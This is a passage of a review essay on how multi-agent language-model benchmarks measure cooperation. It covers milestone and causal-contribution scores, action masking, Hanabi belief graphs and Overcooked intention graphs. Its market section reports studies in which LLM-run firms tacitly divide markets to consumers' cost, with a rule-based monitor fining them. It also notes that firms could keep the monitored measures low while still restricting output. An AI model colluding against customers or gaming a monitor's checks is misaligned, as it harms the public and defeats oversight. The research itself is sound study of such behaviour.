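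KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N · M).

This formula can't distinguish a lone worker from a team that splits the work. With three agents and six milestones, the score is 6/18, or one third, whether one agent reaches all six by itself or each agent reaches two. The team scores higher only if several agents contribute to the same milestone.

The formula also gives larger teams lower scores for dividing up the work. Zhu and colleagues found that the score fell as they added agents to a research task, which they attributed to collaboration becoming more complex. But dividing the same milestones among more agents would lower the score even if they collaborated perfectly.

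MultiAgentBench also has a language model rate the team's communication and planning on a five-point scale. The coordination score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 100. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models tested, 75, but its agents built almost nothing and scored 0.21 out of 100 on the building task. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.5 for coordination and 33.6 on the task.

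### The world of AgentWorld

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask their judge a narrower question, namely which actions helped bring about the result. Their benchmark has 100 tasks written by human annotators and 100 variants generated by Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks take place in an online role-playing game with forests, mines, monsters and more than 380 kinds of item. Each task involves 3 to 20 agents with different roles, skills, belongings and starting places. In one task, a leader has to coordinate lumberjacks in a forest, miners in the mountains and a crafter who turns their materials into a pickaxe.

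In each round, every agent reads a description of its surroundings and calls one of 13 tools, such as harvest, craft, transfer or chat. The tools handle details such as walking to a tree, so scores depend less on navigation skill. Agents can't see one another's observations or reasoning, so they have to coordinate through chat. The paper claims more than 50 rounds, but the limits range from 25 to 55 and average 38. Even so, a team of three can take over 100 actions in an average task. At the end, a program checks whether the team has met the goal.

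### Tracing which actions mattered

Shu and colleagues call their measure Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE). It treats a run as a graph in which every action is a point, and an arrow from x to y means that x helped make y possible. If T is the set of all actions and S the set of actions that directly achieved the goal, the contributing set C contains S and every action from which a path of arrows leads to S. Then

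CCE = |C| / |T|,

the share of all actions that contributed. A failed task scores 0.

To find C, a language model first picks out the actions in S. It then works backward through the rounds, deciding which earlier actions enabled the ones already in the set.

The benchmark's first task shows how this works. A lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. One log makes four sticks, and a staff takes five sticks and a bead, which the wizard already has. Here is an invented and simplified run, without fixed turns:

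| No. | Agent | Action | Helped to enable | Contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lumberjack | Cuts two logs | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | Wizard | Says it is happy to help | – | No |
| 3 | Lumberjack | Gives the logs to the woodworker | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | Woodworker | Wanders off to explore | – | No |
| 5 | Woodworker | Makes eight sticks | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | Woodworker | Gives five sticks to the wizard | 8 | Yes |
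| 7 | Lumberjack | Cuts another log | – | No |
| 8 | Wizard | Makes the staff | (goal) | Yes |

The graph is 1 → 3 → 5 → 6 → 8, with actions 2, 4 and 7 unconnected. Tracing backward from the staff gives C = {1, 3, 5, 6, 8}, so CCE is 5/8, or 0.625. In a real run of the full task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a CCE of 0.444.

The judge is instructed to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues describe CCE as an upper bound on the share of useful actions. For example, if the wizard's message had asked for five sticks, it would probably have counted, raising the score to 6/8.

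CCE alone can't always distinguish a team that shares the work from one in which a single agent does it all. If one of three agents does everything without wasting an action, while the other two each take the same number of actions, all pointless, CCE is one third. A team in which all three contribute but each wastes two-thirds of its actions gets the same score. Computing the share separately for each agent distinguishes the two teams (100%, 0% and 0% in the first, 33% each in the second). Shu and colleagues define this per-agent measure but report only the team score in their main results.

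A team can also score 1 without any interaction, for example if three lumberjacks each cut a third of the required logs. Counting the arrows from one agent's action to another's would reveal this. The staff example has two such arrows, 3 → 5 and 6 → 8, while the lumberjack example would have none.

### Results by model

| Model | Tasks solved | CCE, all tasks | CCE, solved tasks | Messages per task |
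|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.61 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 | 26.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38% | 0.128 | 0.34 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 | 7.5 |

For Muse-Glimmer and DeepSeek, the figure for solved tasks is the overall CCE divided by the success rate. These are all small or older models, so 52% is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

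Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of agents' actions contribute to success even for the best model, and that DeepSeek wastes nearly 88% of its actions. These conclusions depend on counting every action in a failed task as wasted. When DeepSeek's teams succeeded, about 63% of their actions contributed, slightly more than for Gemini's teams. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is more efficient, because the few tasks it solved were probably easier.

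The judge seems fairly reliable. A human annotator agreed with it on 82% of 84 decisions, and two other judge models ranked the four models in the original comparison in the same order.

Shu and colleagues also ran Gemini under other conditions. A single agent with every role and item solved 28.6% of tasks, a team without chat solved 22.9%, and a team in which one agent saw every message and coordinated the others solved 60%. These percentages match 10, 8 and 21 tasks out of 35, so they probably come from a 35-task subset on which the ordinary team solved 19. If so, the team with a coordinator solved only two more tasks than the ordinary team.

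The single agent's result is harder to interpret. It shows that one agent with all the necessary skills can do some of these tasks. But the single agent takes only one action per round, while a team of three takes three, so part of the team's advantage may come from taking more actions rather than from working together well.

### How the teams failed

In Gemini's messages, Shu and colleagues identified 61 errors of six types:

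- stale or redundant messages, such as asking about sticks after the wizard had made the staff (23)
- confusion about roles, such as asking the wrong agent for coal (10)
- factual errors, such as sending gold nuggets and calling them gold ore (9)
- declaring the task finished too early (7)
- polite chatter with no useful content (7)
- contradictory or unworkable instructions (5)

More than a third of the errors therefore came from outdated information about what teammates had done. Sending more messages doesn't necessarily fix this, because chatting uses up an agent's turn. GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. DeepSeek's agents, by contrast, didn't send their first message until round 5 on average, and had been working without a common plan until then.

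### Requirements that a program can check

In AgentWorld, a language model decides after the run which actions helped. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) instead builds requirements for cooperation into the rules of the task, so a program can check them during the run. The four types of requirement are that enough capable agents take part, that they are in the right places, that they act at the right time, and that they have the right tools or materials.

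Their main environment, MA-Crafter, is a survival game in which a team earns points by collecting resources:

| Resource | Agents required | Tool each agent needs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1 | none | 1 |
| Stone | 1 | wooden pickaxe | 10 |
| Coal | 2 | wooden pickaxe | 25 |
| Iron | 3 | stone pickaxe | 25 |
| Diamond | 3 | iron pickaxe | 80 |

To collect coal, two agents with wooden pickaxes have to stand within one step of it and choose "collect" at the same moment. When an attempt fails, the program records a deficit of 1 − min(s, 1) for each requirement, where s measures how fully the agents met it. For example, if s is the share of required agents that were close enough, and only one of the two was, the spatial deficit is 0.5.

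COOP² also has to translate agents' plans, which are written in sentences, into the single moves that advance the game. Software does this translation. At any moment, an agent is reasoning, waiting for others, carrying out its plan or dealing with an interruption, and the game moves forward only when every agent has a plan. Between game steps, the system records all messages and changes of plan, then the agents' joint action and its effect on each task. A researcher can therefore start with, for example, a leader's message about coal, find the plan a worker made in response, and see that the attempt failed because the worker had no pickaxe.

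Each run has a time limit in real seconds as well as a limit on game steps, so thinking and talking leave less time for acting. The results for teams of three GPT-5.4 agents show how much this matters:

| Communication | Score | Game steps | Messages | Tool and material deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 809 | 100 | 0 | 0.24 |
| One leader | 267 | 68 | 37 | 0.11 |
| Speaking in a fixed order | 182 | 54 | 27 | 0.07 |

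Agents that talked were better prepared when they tried to collect something, but they completed fewer steps. The lost steps probably lowered scores disproportionately, since a team has to gather wood and make tools before it can reach the most valuable resources. Scores varied widely over the five runs in each condition (the average of 809 had a standard deviation of 406). Communication helped some weaker teams. For example, with six GPT-5.4-mini agents, a leader raised the average score from 87 to 142.

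Even a score of 809 doesn't prove cooperation, because an agent can mine stone alone and 80 stones would earn almost as much. The records are more informative, showing GPT-5.4 agents moving on from wood to tools and more advanced resources. Their spatial deficit of 0.43 suggests they often tried to collect something without enough partners nearby.

In a second environment, a heavy block moves only if several agents push the same side at once. Timing deficits there ranged from 0.12 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.06 in MA-Crafter, so the same models can fail at different parts of cooperation depending on the task.

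Yang and colleagues also use the requirements to prevent failures. Their repair method checks plans before the agents act, predicts which requirement they will miss, and opens a chat among the agents concerned. In one run, a team switched from gathering wood to making tools after one of these chats. They report that the method improves success, but they describe only this run and give no averages.

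### Separating progress from coordination in ALEM

Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, divide the reward into two parts. In their benchmark, ALEM, three agents explore, craft and fight through a survival world with nine levels. They earn base reward for ordinary achievements, such as making a sword or entering a dungeon, and coordination reward for achievements that involve joint work. Base reward measures progress in the game, so a high base score doesn't mean an agent is selfish.

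Some joint tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same turn. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a time limit. The trees, ores, creatures and building sites that require joint work change from episode to episode, so agents can't memorise a fixed pattern. A single number, α, sets the difficulty. For example, an agent attempting a job outside its role succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is 70% on the easy setting and 10% on the hard one.

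These are the results on the hard setting, as percentages of the maximum reward of each type:

| Agents | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
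| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 has the second-highest base score of the language models, but it has the same coordination score as Llama 3.3 70B, which made about an eighth as much base progress. Ranking by the total alone would put GPT-5.4 in second place and hide its weak coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated about as well as agents that had practised in this world for a billion steps.

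GPT-5.4's agents coordinated little, but they traded more than any other model's, an average of 48.9 times compared with 29.3 for Gemini's. Trading may have been easier because an agent can give a teammate a resource from any distance, whereas many joint tasks require agents to meet at a target and act together.

However, base reward doesn't measure only individual ability. Gemma 4 31B's base score was 12.8% when it played alone and 7.3% in the full hard version, so having to coordinate also slows ordinary progress. A solo run of GPT-5.4 in ALEM would provide a reference point, like the solo test Wu and colleagues use to choose which tasks to score.

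### Removing communication, memory and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the scaffold for two models on the hard setting. Each cell gives the base score followed by the coordination score:

| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 13.8 / 17.5 | 7.3 / 8.8 |
| No communication | 11.6 / 5.3 | 8.3 / 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.6 / 13.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 |
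| Less reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 10.3 / 9.7 | 4.6 / 5.5 |

Removing communication cut both models' coordination scores by more than half but had a much smaller effect on their base progress scores. Reducing reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so the benefit of reasoning isn't specific to coordination.

Private notes made a difference only for Gemini, which often used them to plan its next few turns. Gemma mostly wrote down its current position and status, which the next observation would include anyway. Agents without notes could still see their last eight observations and actions, so this test doesn't show what would happen to an agent with no memory at all.

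Communication was essential in ALEM, but in COOP² it cut GPT-5.4's score by two-thirds or more. Much of the difference may arise because ALEM agents can attach a message to any action without penalty, while a message in COOP² takes up real time. In AgentWorld, it takes up a turn. Benchmarks will tend to favour talkative teams when messages carry no penalty, and agents that can manage without talking when time is short.

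Tessera and colleagues also built a mixed team from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. It scored within 0.1 percentage points of the average score of the three single-model teams, so one strong coordinator didn't raise the others to its level.

### Auditing the benchmarks

Zhang proposes checking whether a multi-agent benchmark reports more than task success. The audit has four dimensions:

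- task success
- parallel efficiency, such as the speed-up over a single agent and the share of agents' actions that serve the task
- collaboration quality, such as how many messages merely repeat earlier ones
- overhead, such as the tokens (units of text) spent on coordination and how far one bad message spreads errors

A benchmark passes if it reports at least three of them. In Zhang's collection, which runs to 4 May 2026, most benchmarks report only success, and no open benchmark reports all four. MultiAgentBench reports success and, depending on the task, parts of efficiency and collaboration quality. Zhang alone selected and labelled the benchmarks, so the result may not hold for the whole field.

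The audit doesn't rate the three newer benchmarks. AgentWorld would probably pass, since CCE is close to one of Zhang's efficiency measures and the analysis of messages covers collaboration quality. There is also a good case for passing COOP², which reports scores, requirement deficits and decision times. ALEM would probably fail because it reports neither speed-up nor cost, even though it separates coordination from general progress more clearly than the others. The audit also credits benchmarks for reporting a type of measure without testing whether the measure works. MultiAgentBench's milestone score could therefore count in its favour even though it can't show whether one agent did all the work.

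Zhang objects to relying on success alone mainly because a team can succeed more often by using more computation, for example by making many attempts in parallel. *MAC-Bench* (2026) controls for this by giving a single agent and four multi-agent systems the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens on each task. *TeamBench* (2026), which uses software permissions to keep agents in separate roles, compared teams with single agents across 13 models. On average, the teams rarely did better, and a team's gain depended strongly on how well the model performed alone.

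## Graphs of permitted actions: a simulated market, Hanabi and Overcooked

When an agent in COOP² tries to mine coal without a partner, the attempt fails and the program records what was missing. A designer could instead withhold the action until a partner arrives. The team would then make no failed attempts of this kind, even though the model was no better at working with others. Similarly, removing selfish actions such as hoarding makes an agent look more generous.

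### Removing an action

A permitted-action graph is a set of states joined by arrows, and an agent may take only the actions on the arrows leaving its current state. Suppose an agent with spare food starts in a state called *free*, where it may share, hoard or wait. If it promises food to a neighbour, it moves to a state called *promised*, where it may share or wait but not hoard.

The restricted policy gives every forbidden action a probability of zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. If π(a|s) is the model's own probability of choosing action a in state s, and A(s) is the set of actions permitted there, a permitted action gets the new probability

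π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), summing over every b in A(s).

Suppose the model would share with probability 0.3, hoard with probability 0.5 and wait with probability 0.2. Removing hoarding from the permitted actions doubles the probability of sharing to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 and of waiting to 0.4, without any change to the model.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes how software does this for neural networks that play games. The network gives each action a score, and the software replaces the scores of invalid actions with a large negative number before converting scores into probabilities. A scaffold around a language model more often either rejects a forbidden reply and asks again or lists the permitted actions in the prompt. Asking again also gives 0.6 and 0.4 if the model's probabilities stay the same after a rejection.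 Listing the permitted actions changes the model's input, so it may change the probabilities in ways the formula doesn't capture.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) uses a softer restriction. Logical rules give each action a probability of being acceptable. Software multiplies the agent's own probability of choosing each action by this value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the rules give hoarding a probability of 0.2 and the other two actions a probability of 1, the agent in the example shares with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.5.

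In a stag hunt, unrestricted agents that learned by trial and error came to hunt hares, earned about 2 points a round and scored 0.01 for cooperation. Agents with a rule against hunting hares earned 5 points and scored 1.00. The higher payoff shows that the rule led both agents to a better outcome. The cooperation score adds no further evidence, because it is defined as the probability of obeying the rule. The rule left only one action, so even an agent choosing at random would have scored 1.00.

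Scores for obeying rules are also hard to compare across sets of rules. In a stag hunt on a grid, Chatterji and Acar compared weak rules, which required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, with strong rules, which promoted it everywhere. Agents scored 0.96 for obeying the weak rules and 0.95 for the strong ones, but caught about 13 stags per episode under the weak rules and 77 under the strong ones.

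Restrictions can also affect agents they don't cover. In a five-player public goods game, the researchers forced some agents to contribute and left the others free. The free agents contributed more if they shared parts of their neural network with the restricted ones, even when contributing lowered their rewards. A group average doesn't separate this effect from the forced contributions. For example, if two of the five must contribute and the other three never do, the cooperation rate is 40% although nobody chose to cooperate.

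An agent that learns under a restriction may come to depend on it. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game while masking many of the invalid actions. On the largest map, these agents scored 40 points per episode. When the researchers removed the mask, the same agents scored 17 and took roughly 150 invalid actions per episode, out of at most 200 actions. Masking removes the learning signal for invalid actions, so the agents never learned to avoid them. Penalties provide that signal, but agents trained with penalties on this map scored at most 0.5 points because they rarely found a valid action that earned a reward.

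### Blocking, penalising and describing

Researchers use graphs of actions in several ways, which have different effects on a score:

- A *blocking graph* makes some actions impossible, as in the examples above.
- A *penalty graph* leaves an action available but attaches a consequence to it, such as a fine. The agent's probabilities change only if it responds to the consequence.
- A *descriptive graph* is a researcher's record of what agents did. It has no effect on their behaviour.

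*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name for a learned map of which of the agents' choices fit together. Unlike a graph of permitted actions, this map does not forbid any actions.

### A market in which cooperation is the harm

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a penalty graph could stop two simulated firms from dividing a market between them. Cooperation between the firms is collusion here, so less of it is better.

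The study uses Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. There are two firms and two products, A and B. If the firms together make Q units of a product, its price is 100 − Q/2 dollars. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each firm can make up to 100 units a round across both products. A language model told to maximise long-run profit runs each firm. It sees past prices, quantities and profits and keeps notes for later rounds, but it can't talk to its competitor.

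Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) introduced this market in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. In one run, two copies of GPT-4.1 each took over one product completely, and neither returned to the product it had left. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its level under competition.

### Measuring collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure two signs of market division, concentration and specialisation. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, HHI = Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is firm i's share of a product's sales. With two firms, the HHI runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. They measure specialisation with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products divided by the mean. The CV is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both products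 and 1 for a firm that makes only one.

Even competing firms specialise somewhat when their costs differ. The researchers therefore compute how far each measure exceeds its value in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing its quantities alone:

excess = (observed value − equilibrium value) / equilibrium value.

The two excesses determine a collusion tier:

| Tier | Condition |
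|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | neither excess is above 0 |
| 1, mild | any positive excess below the limits for tier 2 |
| 2, moderate | CV excess above 0.25, or HHI excess above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | CV excess above 0.75, or HHI excess above 0.50, or both above 0.50 and 0.30 respectively |
| 4, severe | CV excess above 1.50, or HHI excess above 0.80, or both above 1.00 and 0.50 respectively |

The formulas let us check how well the tier tracks harm to customers. The table below works out four possible outcomes in which both firms behave the same way. The third is based on a pattern that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe from the earlier study, in which agents often settled on quantities of about 80 and 5.

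| | Competition | Full division | Division with high output | Even split with low output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of a firm's cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Units of its dearer product | 26.7 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70.00 | $57.50 | $70.00 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 | $1,438 | $1,500 |
| HHI | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| CV | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
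| Customers' surplus (competition = 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Under full division, the firms together earn $3,600 a round, compared with $2,889 under competition. A benchmark that computed group welfare from the agents' payoffs would score the cartel higher than competition, because the customers aren't agents and have no payoffs in the game.

The tier measures market division, which often accompanies harm to customers, but the last two columns show that each can occur without the other. Firms that divide the market but produce a lot score as severe colluders, even though customers pay less than under competition. Firms that split both products evenly and hold back output score 0 while charging the full monopoly price.

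Firms can also divide a market without limiting production. If one firm floods the market with 80 units of A, the other profits most by making only 10. Lin and colleagues measured market division and customers' surplus separately, and found that many of their six models divided the market but only a few limited production at customers' expense.

### The governance graph

The graph has five states:

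| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Active | starts here, or returns after good conduct or when a sanction expires | none |
| Warning | monitoring detects signs of collusion | a public notice |
| Fined | the signs continue | a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 |
| Suspended | coordination persists | no production for a fixed period, such as 5 rounds |
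| Credited | the firm spends a credit earned through good conduct | a short period of rehabilitation before returning to Active |

Two ordinary programs enforce the graph. The Oracle checks public market data for four signs: firms changing quantities together, quantities staying unusually similar, high concentration and high specialisation. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. The Controller then moves the firm along an arrow in the graph, applies the consequence and logs it. Every round, each firm reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

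Most of these arrows limit the Controller, which can impose only the sanctions that the graph allows. An active, warned or fined firm can still choose any quantities within its capacity, and only suspension stops it from producing. The graph therefore mainly governs penalties, whereas the simulator in Rehm's fishery enforced catch limits directly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that collusion is deterred when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, full division raises a firm's profit by $356 a round. If the only loss is a first-level fine of 35%, or $630, the probability of a fine has to be at least 56% to deter collusion. With a fine of 100%, a probability of 20% is enough.

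### Results of the market study

The researchers compared three regimes. In the *ungoverned* regime, agents had only the market instructions. In the *constitutional* regime, the prompt also contained a fixed text prohibiting collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, but nothing enforced it. In the *institutional* regime, the governance graph was active. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings had 15 runs, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

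| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the higher CV excess in each run | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

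The firms had read about the penalties, but 81 of the 90 runs still had at least one sanction. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, an average of almost five fines per run across all 90. The low tiers therefore describe firms under continuing enforcement and aren't evidence that the same agents would compete if it stopped. The Controller also rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm, because the coordination hadn't lasted long enough, so most of the blocked actions in this study were the enforcer's.

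It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms in the institutional regime also received notices with instructions to diversify across products, feedback on whether they were making progress, and the penalties. The constitutional text also prohibited specialisation, but firms received no feedback under it. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the fines.

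Without governance, the two firms earned an average total of $79,829, equal to about 28 rounds of their combined competitive profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, the firms earned little more than half of what they would have earned by competing. Successful price-raising should have lifted their profits above the competitive level. Many of the severe scores may therefore come from firms that divided the market and overproduced, as in the third column of the earlier table.

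Profits fell further under the graph, but fines contributed to that fall, so it doesn't show that customers paid less. Customers' surplus would show directly whether they did. It would also help check the enforcement, because the Oracle monitors concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that determine the tier. Firms could learn to keep both low while still limiting output, although the Oracle might then detect that their quantities were too similar. No run in any regime scored tier 0, so the extreme case in the last column of that table didn't occur.

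### A belief graph in Hanabi

In the market, the sellers' cooperation was the problem. Hanabi is a card game in which all players share one score and see everyone's cards but their own. The difficulty is working out what the others know. Players build a pile in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order.

Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, gave models a belief graph, a structured record of what each player knows about the cards and what players think the others know. By itself, such a graph restricts nothing. The researchers used it in three ways:

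- as text in the prompt
- to compute a ranked shortlist of three actions, from which the model had to choose
- to compute the same kind of shortlist as advice, which the model could ignore

Strong models solved five of the six test situations almost every time, whatever graph they had. The difficult one, a finesse, involves a misleading hint. For example, the green pile stands at 1, and a partner gives the player a hint about a green card that is probably a 3. The player should wait, although playing the card seems natural, because the partner probably holds the green 2, which has to be played first.

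These are the success rates on the finesse:

| Model | No graph | Correct graph in prompt | Optional shortlist | Compulsory shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 20% | about 20% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10% | 80% | 100% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% or 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The prompt graph greatly helped the weaker Gemini model but did not help the stronger one. With a false graph, the weaker model's success rate fell to 4%, so it was clearly using the graph's content. But the correct graph also included the sentence "Do not play card 3", which nearly gives the answer, so some of the gain may come from following an instruction rather than from reasoning about beliefs.

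The headline result, the stronger model's jump from 20% to 100% with a compulsory shortlist, is based on few trials. The test of the shortlist had 60 trials, so at most ten were on the finesse if the researchers divided them evenly among the six situations. The 20% comes from 120 trials, or about 20 on the finesse, spread over four versions of the prompt. The optional shortlist had 20 trials per model.

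The optional shortlist already brought this model to 95%, so forcing it to choose from the list added little. The published examples of the optional list still include the mistaken move. In them, the planner (the program that computes the list) scores waiting at +0.95, discarding at +0.10 and playing at −0.40. If the compulsory list looked the same, it didn't block the mistake. The model improved because the planner had already computed the right move, and a simple program that always took the top option would presumably also have scored 100%.

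As a control, Sun and colleagues gave the model a random shortlist. It scored 67% across the six situations and 0% on the finesse. This shows that not just any shortlist helps, but a random one can leave out the right move, and then even a perfect player would fail.

Llama's results are harder to explain. It ignored the optional advice and played the card in 18 of 20 trials, although in the same experiment it solved the finesse every time without any shortlist. In a separate experiment, it solved the finesse in only six of ten trials without a graph, so the different prompts evidently had a large effect. Qwen3 235B without explicit reasoning failed the finesse every time, however the graph was used, so a compulsory shortlist doesn't guarantee success.

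### From one move to a whole game

Success on the finesse did not carry over to complete games. These are the average scores of teams of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Information in the prompt | Games | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the game so far | 12 | 2.8 |
| No transcript | 18 | 4.2 |
| No transcript, with strategy advice | 5 | 3.2 |
| No transcript, with the planner | 13 | 4.5 |
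| No transcript, with shared conventions | 5 | 6.4 |
| No transcript, with conventions and a record of the partner's knowledge | 12 | 3.9 |

Adding the planner raised the average by only 0.3 points. Shared conventions, which tell players how to interpret one another's hints, seem to help more. But the score of 6.4 comes from only five games, and the similar version scored 3.9 over 12 games. In a small test with Gemini alone (five games per condition), the belief graph and the planner together scored 1.2 points, the same as having neither, and each on its own scored 0.6.

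The low scores aren't typical of language models in this game. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 40 games each. Models with built-in reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally scored above 13, and the best averaged between 15 and 18. Judging a graph by its effect in a scaffold that already scores poorly is therefore risky.

In that study, a richer prompt had the opposite effect to the one Sun and colleagues found. The prompt listed what each card could still be, gave strategy advice and told the model to estimate probabilities step by step. Reasoning models usually improved, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini, while all but one of the models without reasoning did worse. The list of possible cards may not have caused the improvement. In a separate test with Grok-3-mini, removing the list from a similar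 prompt raised the score from 14.5 to 15.4, but the test used only one deal of the cards, played ten times with each prompt.

Ramesh and colleagues also have models choose each move from a list of legal ones. This list is itself a mild blocking graph, since it prevents rule violations but leaves every foolish legal move available. The planner's shortlist is a much stronger intervention because it shows the model which legal moves to prefer.

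### Graphs drawn from Overcooked play

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a graph from the observed behaviour of agents playing Overcooked. The agents were neural networks trained for the game, not language models. The researchers observed 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and reduced each situation to a few facts, such as what the cook was holding, whether the soup was ready and which way the nearest onion was. Each distinct set of facts is a state, and each arrow records how often the agent took an action in that state and what happened next.

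The researcher then proposes goals that might explain the behaviour, which the study calls desires. Each desire is defined by a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For example, the desire to serve soup applies when a cook is at the serving window with soup, and the action is to hand it over. The other two desires were to start a new soup and to add onions to one already begun.

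An agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so, starting from its current state. Adding up every path through the graph that leads to the goal gives

I(s) = Σ P(path from s) · P(fulfilling action at the end of the path).

Suppose a cook at the serving window hands over the soup with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves and never returns. Its intention to serve the soup is then 0.8 at the window. If a cook one step away reaches the window with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves for good, its intention is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers set a commitment threshold, such as 0.5, and say that the agent has an intention only when this value is above the threshold.

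This yields two measures. Interpretability is the share of time the agent has at least one intention above the threshold. Reliability is the probability that it fulfils such an intention. A higher threshold usually makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

In one kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks. One has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving window. At a threshold of 0.5, one trained cook on the side with the pots had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. Its partner had none of the three intentions, because it could reach neither the pots nor the window. The team could not have made soup without the onions the partner passed across, but the measure missed this contribution because the desires did not include passing ingredients.

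Gaps in the graph can also help a researcher find where cooperation broke down. In one episode in the same kitchen, a cook had no detectable intention between steps 200 and 280. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that both pots held finished soup during this period, but the partner kept sending onions instead of a plate. A measure of activity alone might have classified the cook as idle.

The graphs can also suggest whether an agent responds to its partner. The researchers built copies of agents that chose actions at the frequencies recorded in the graph. In the divided kitchen, a copy of one agent earned nothing when the graph left out its partner's position, and about as much as the original when the graph included it. Adding what the partner was holding made no difference. The original probably adjusted to its partner's position, although including the position may only have kept the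 copy from getting stuck.

### Reporting a restricted score

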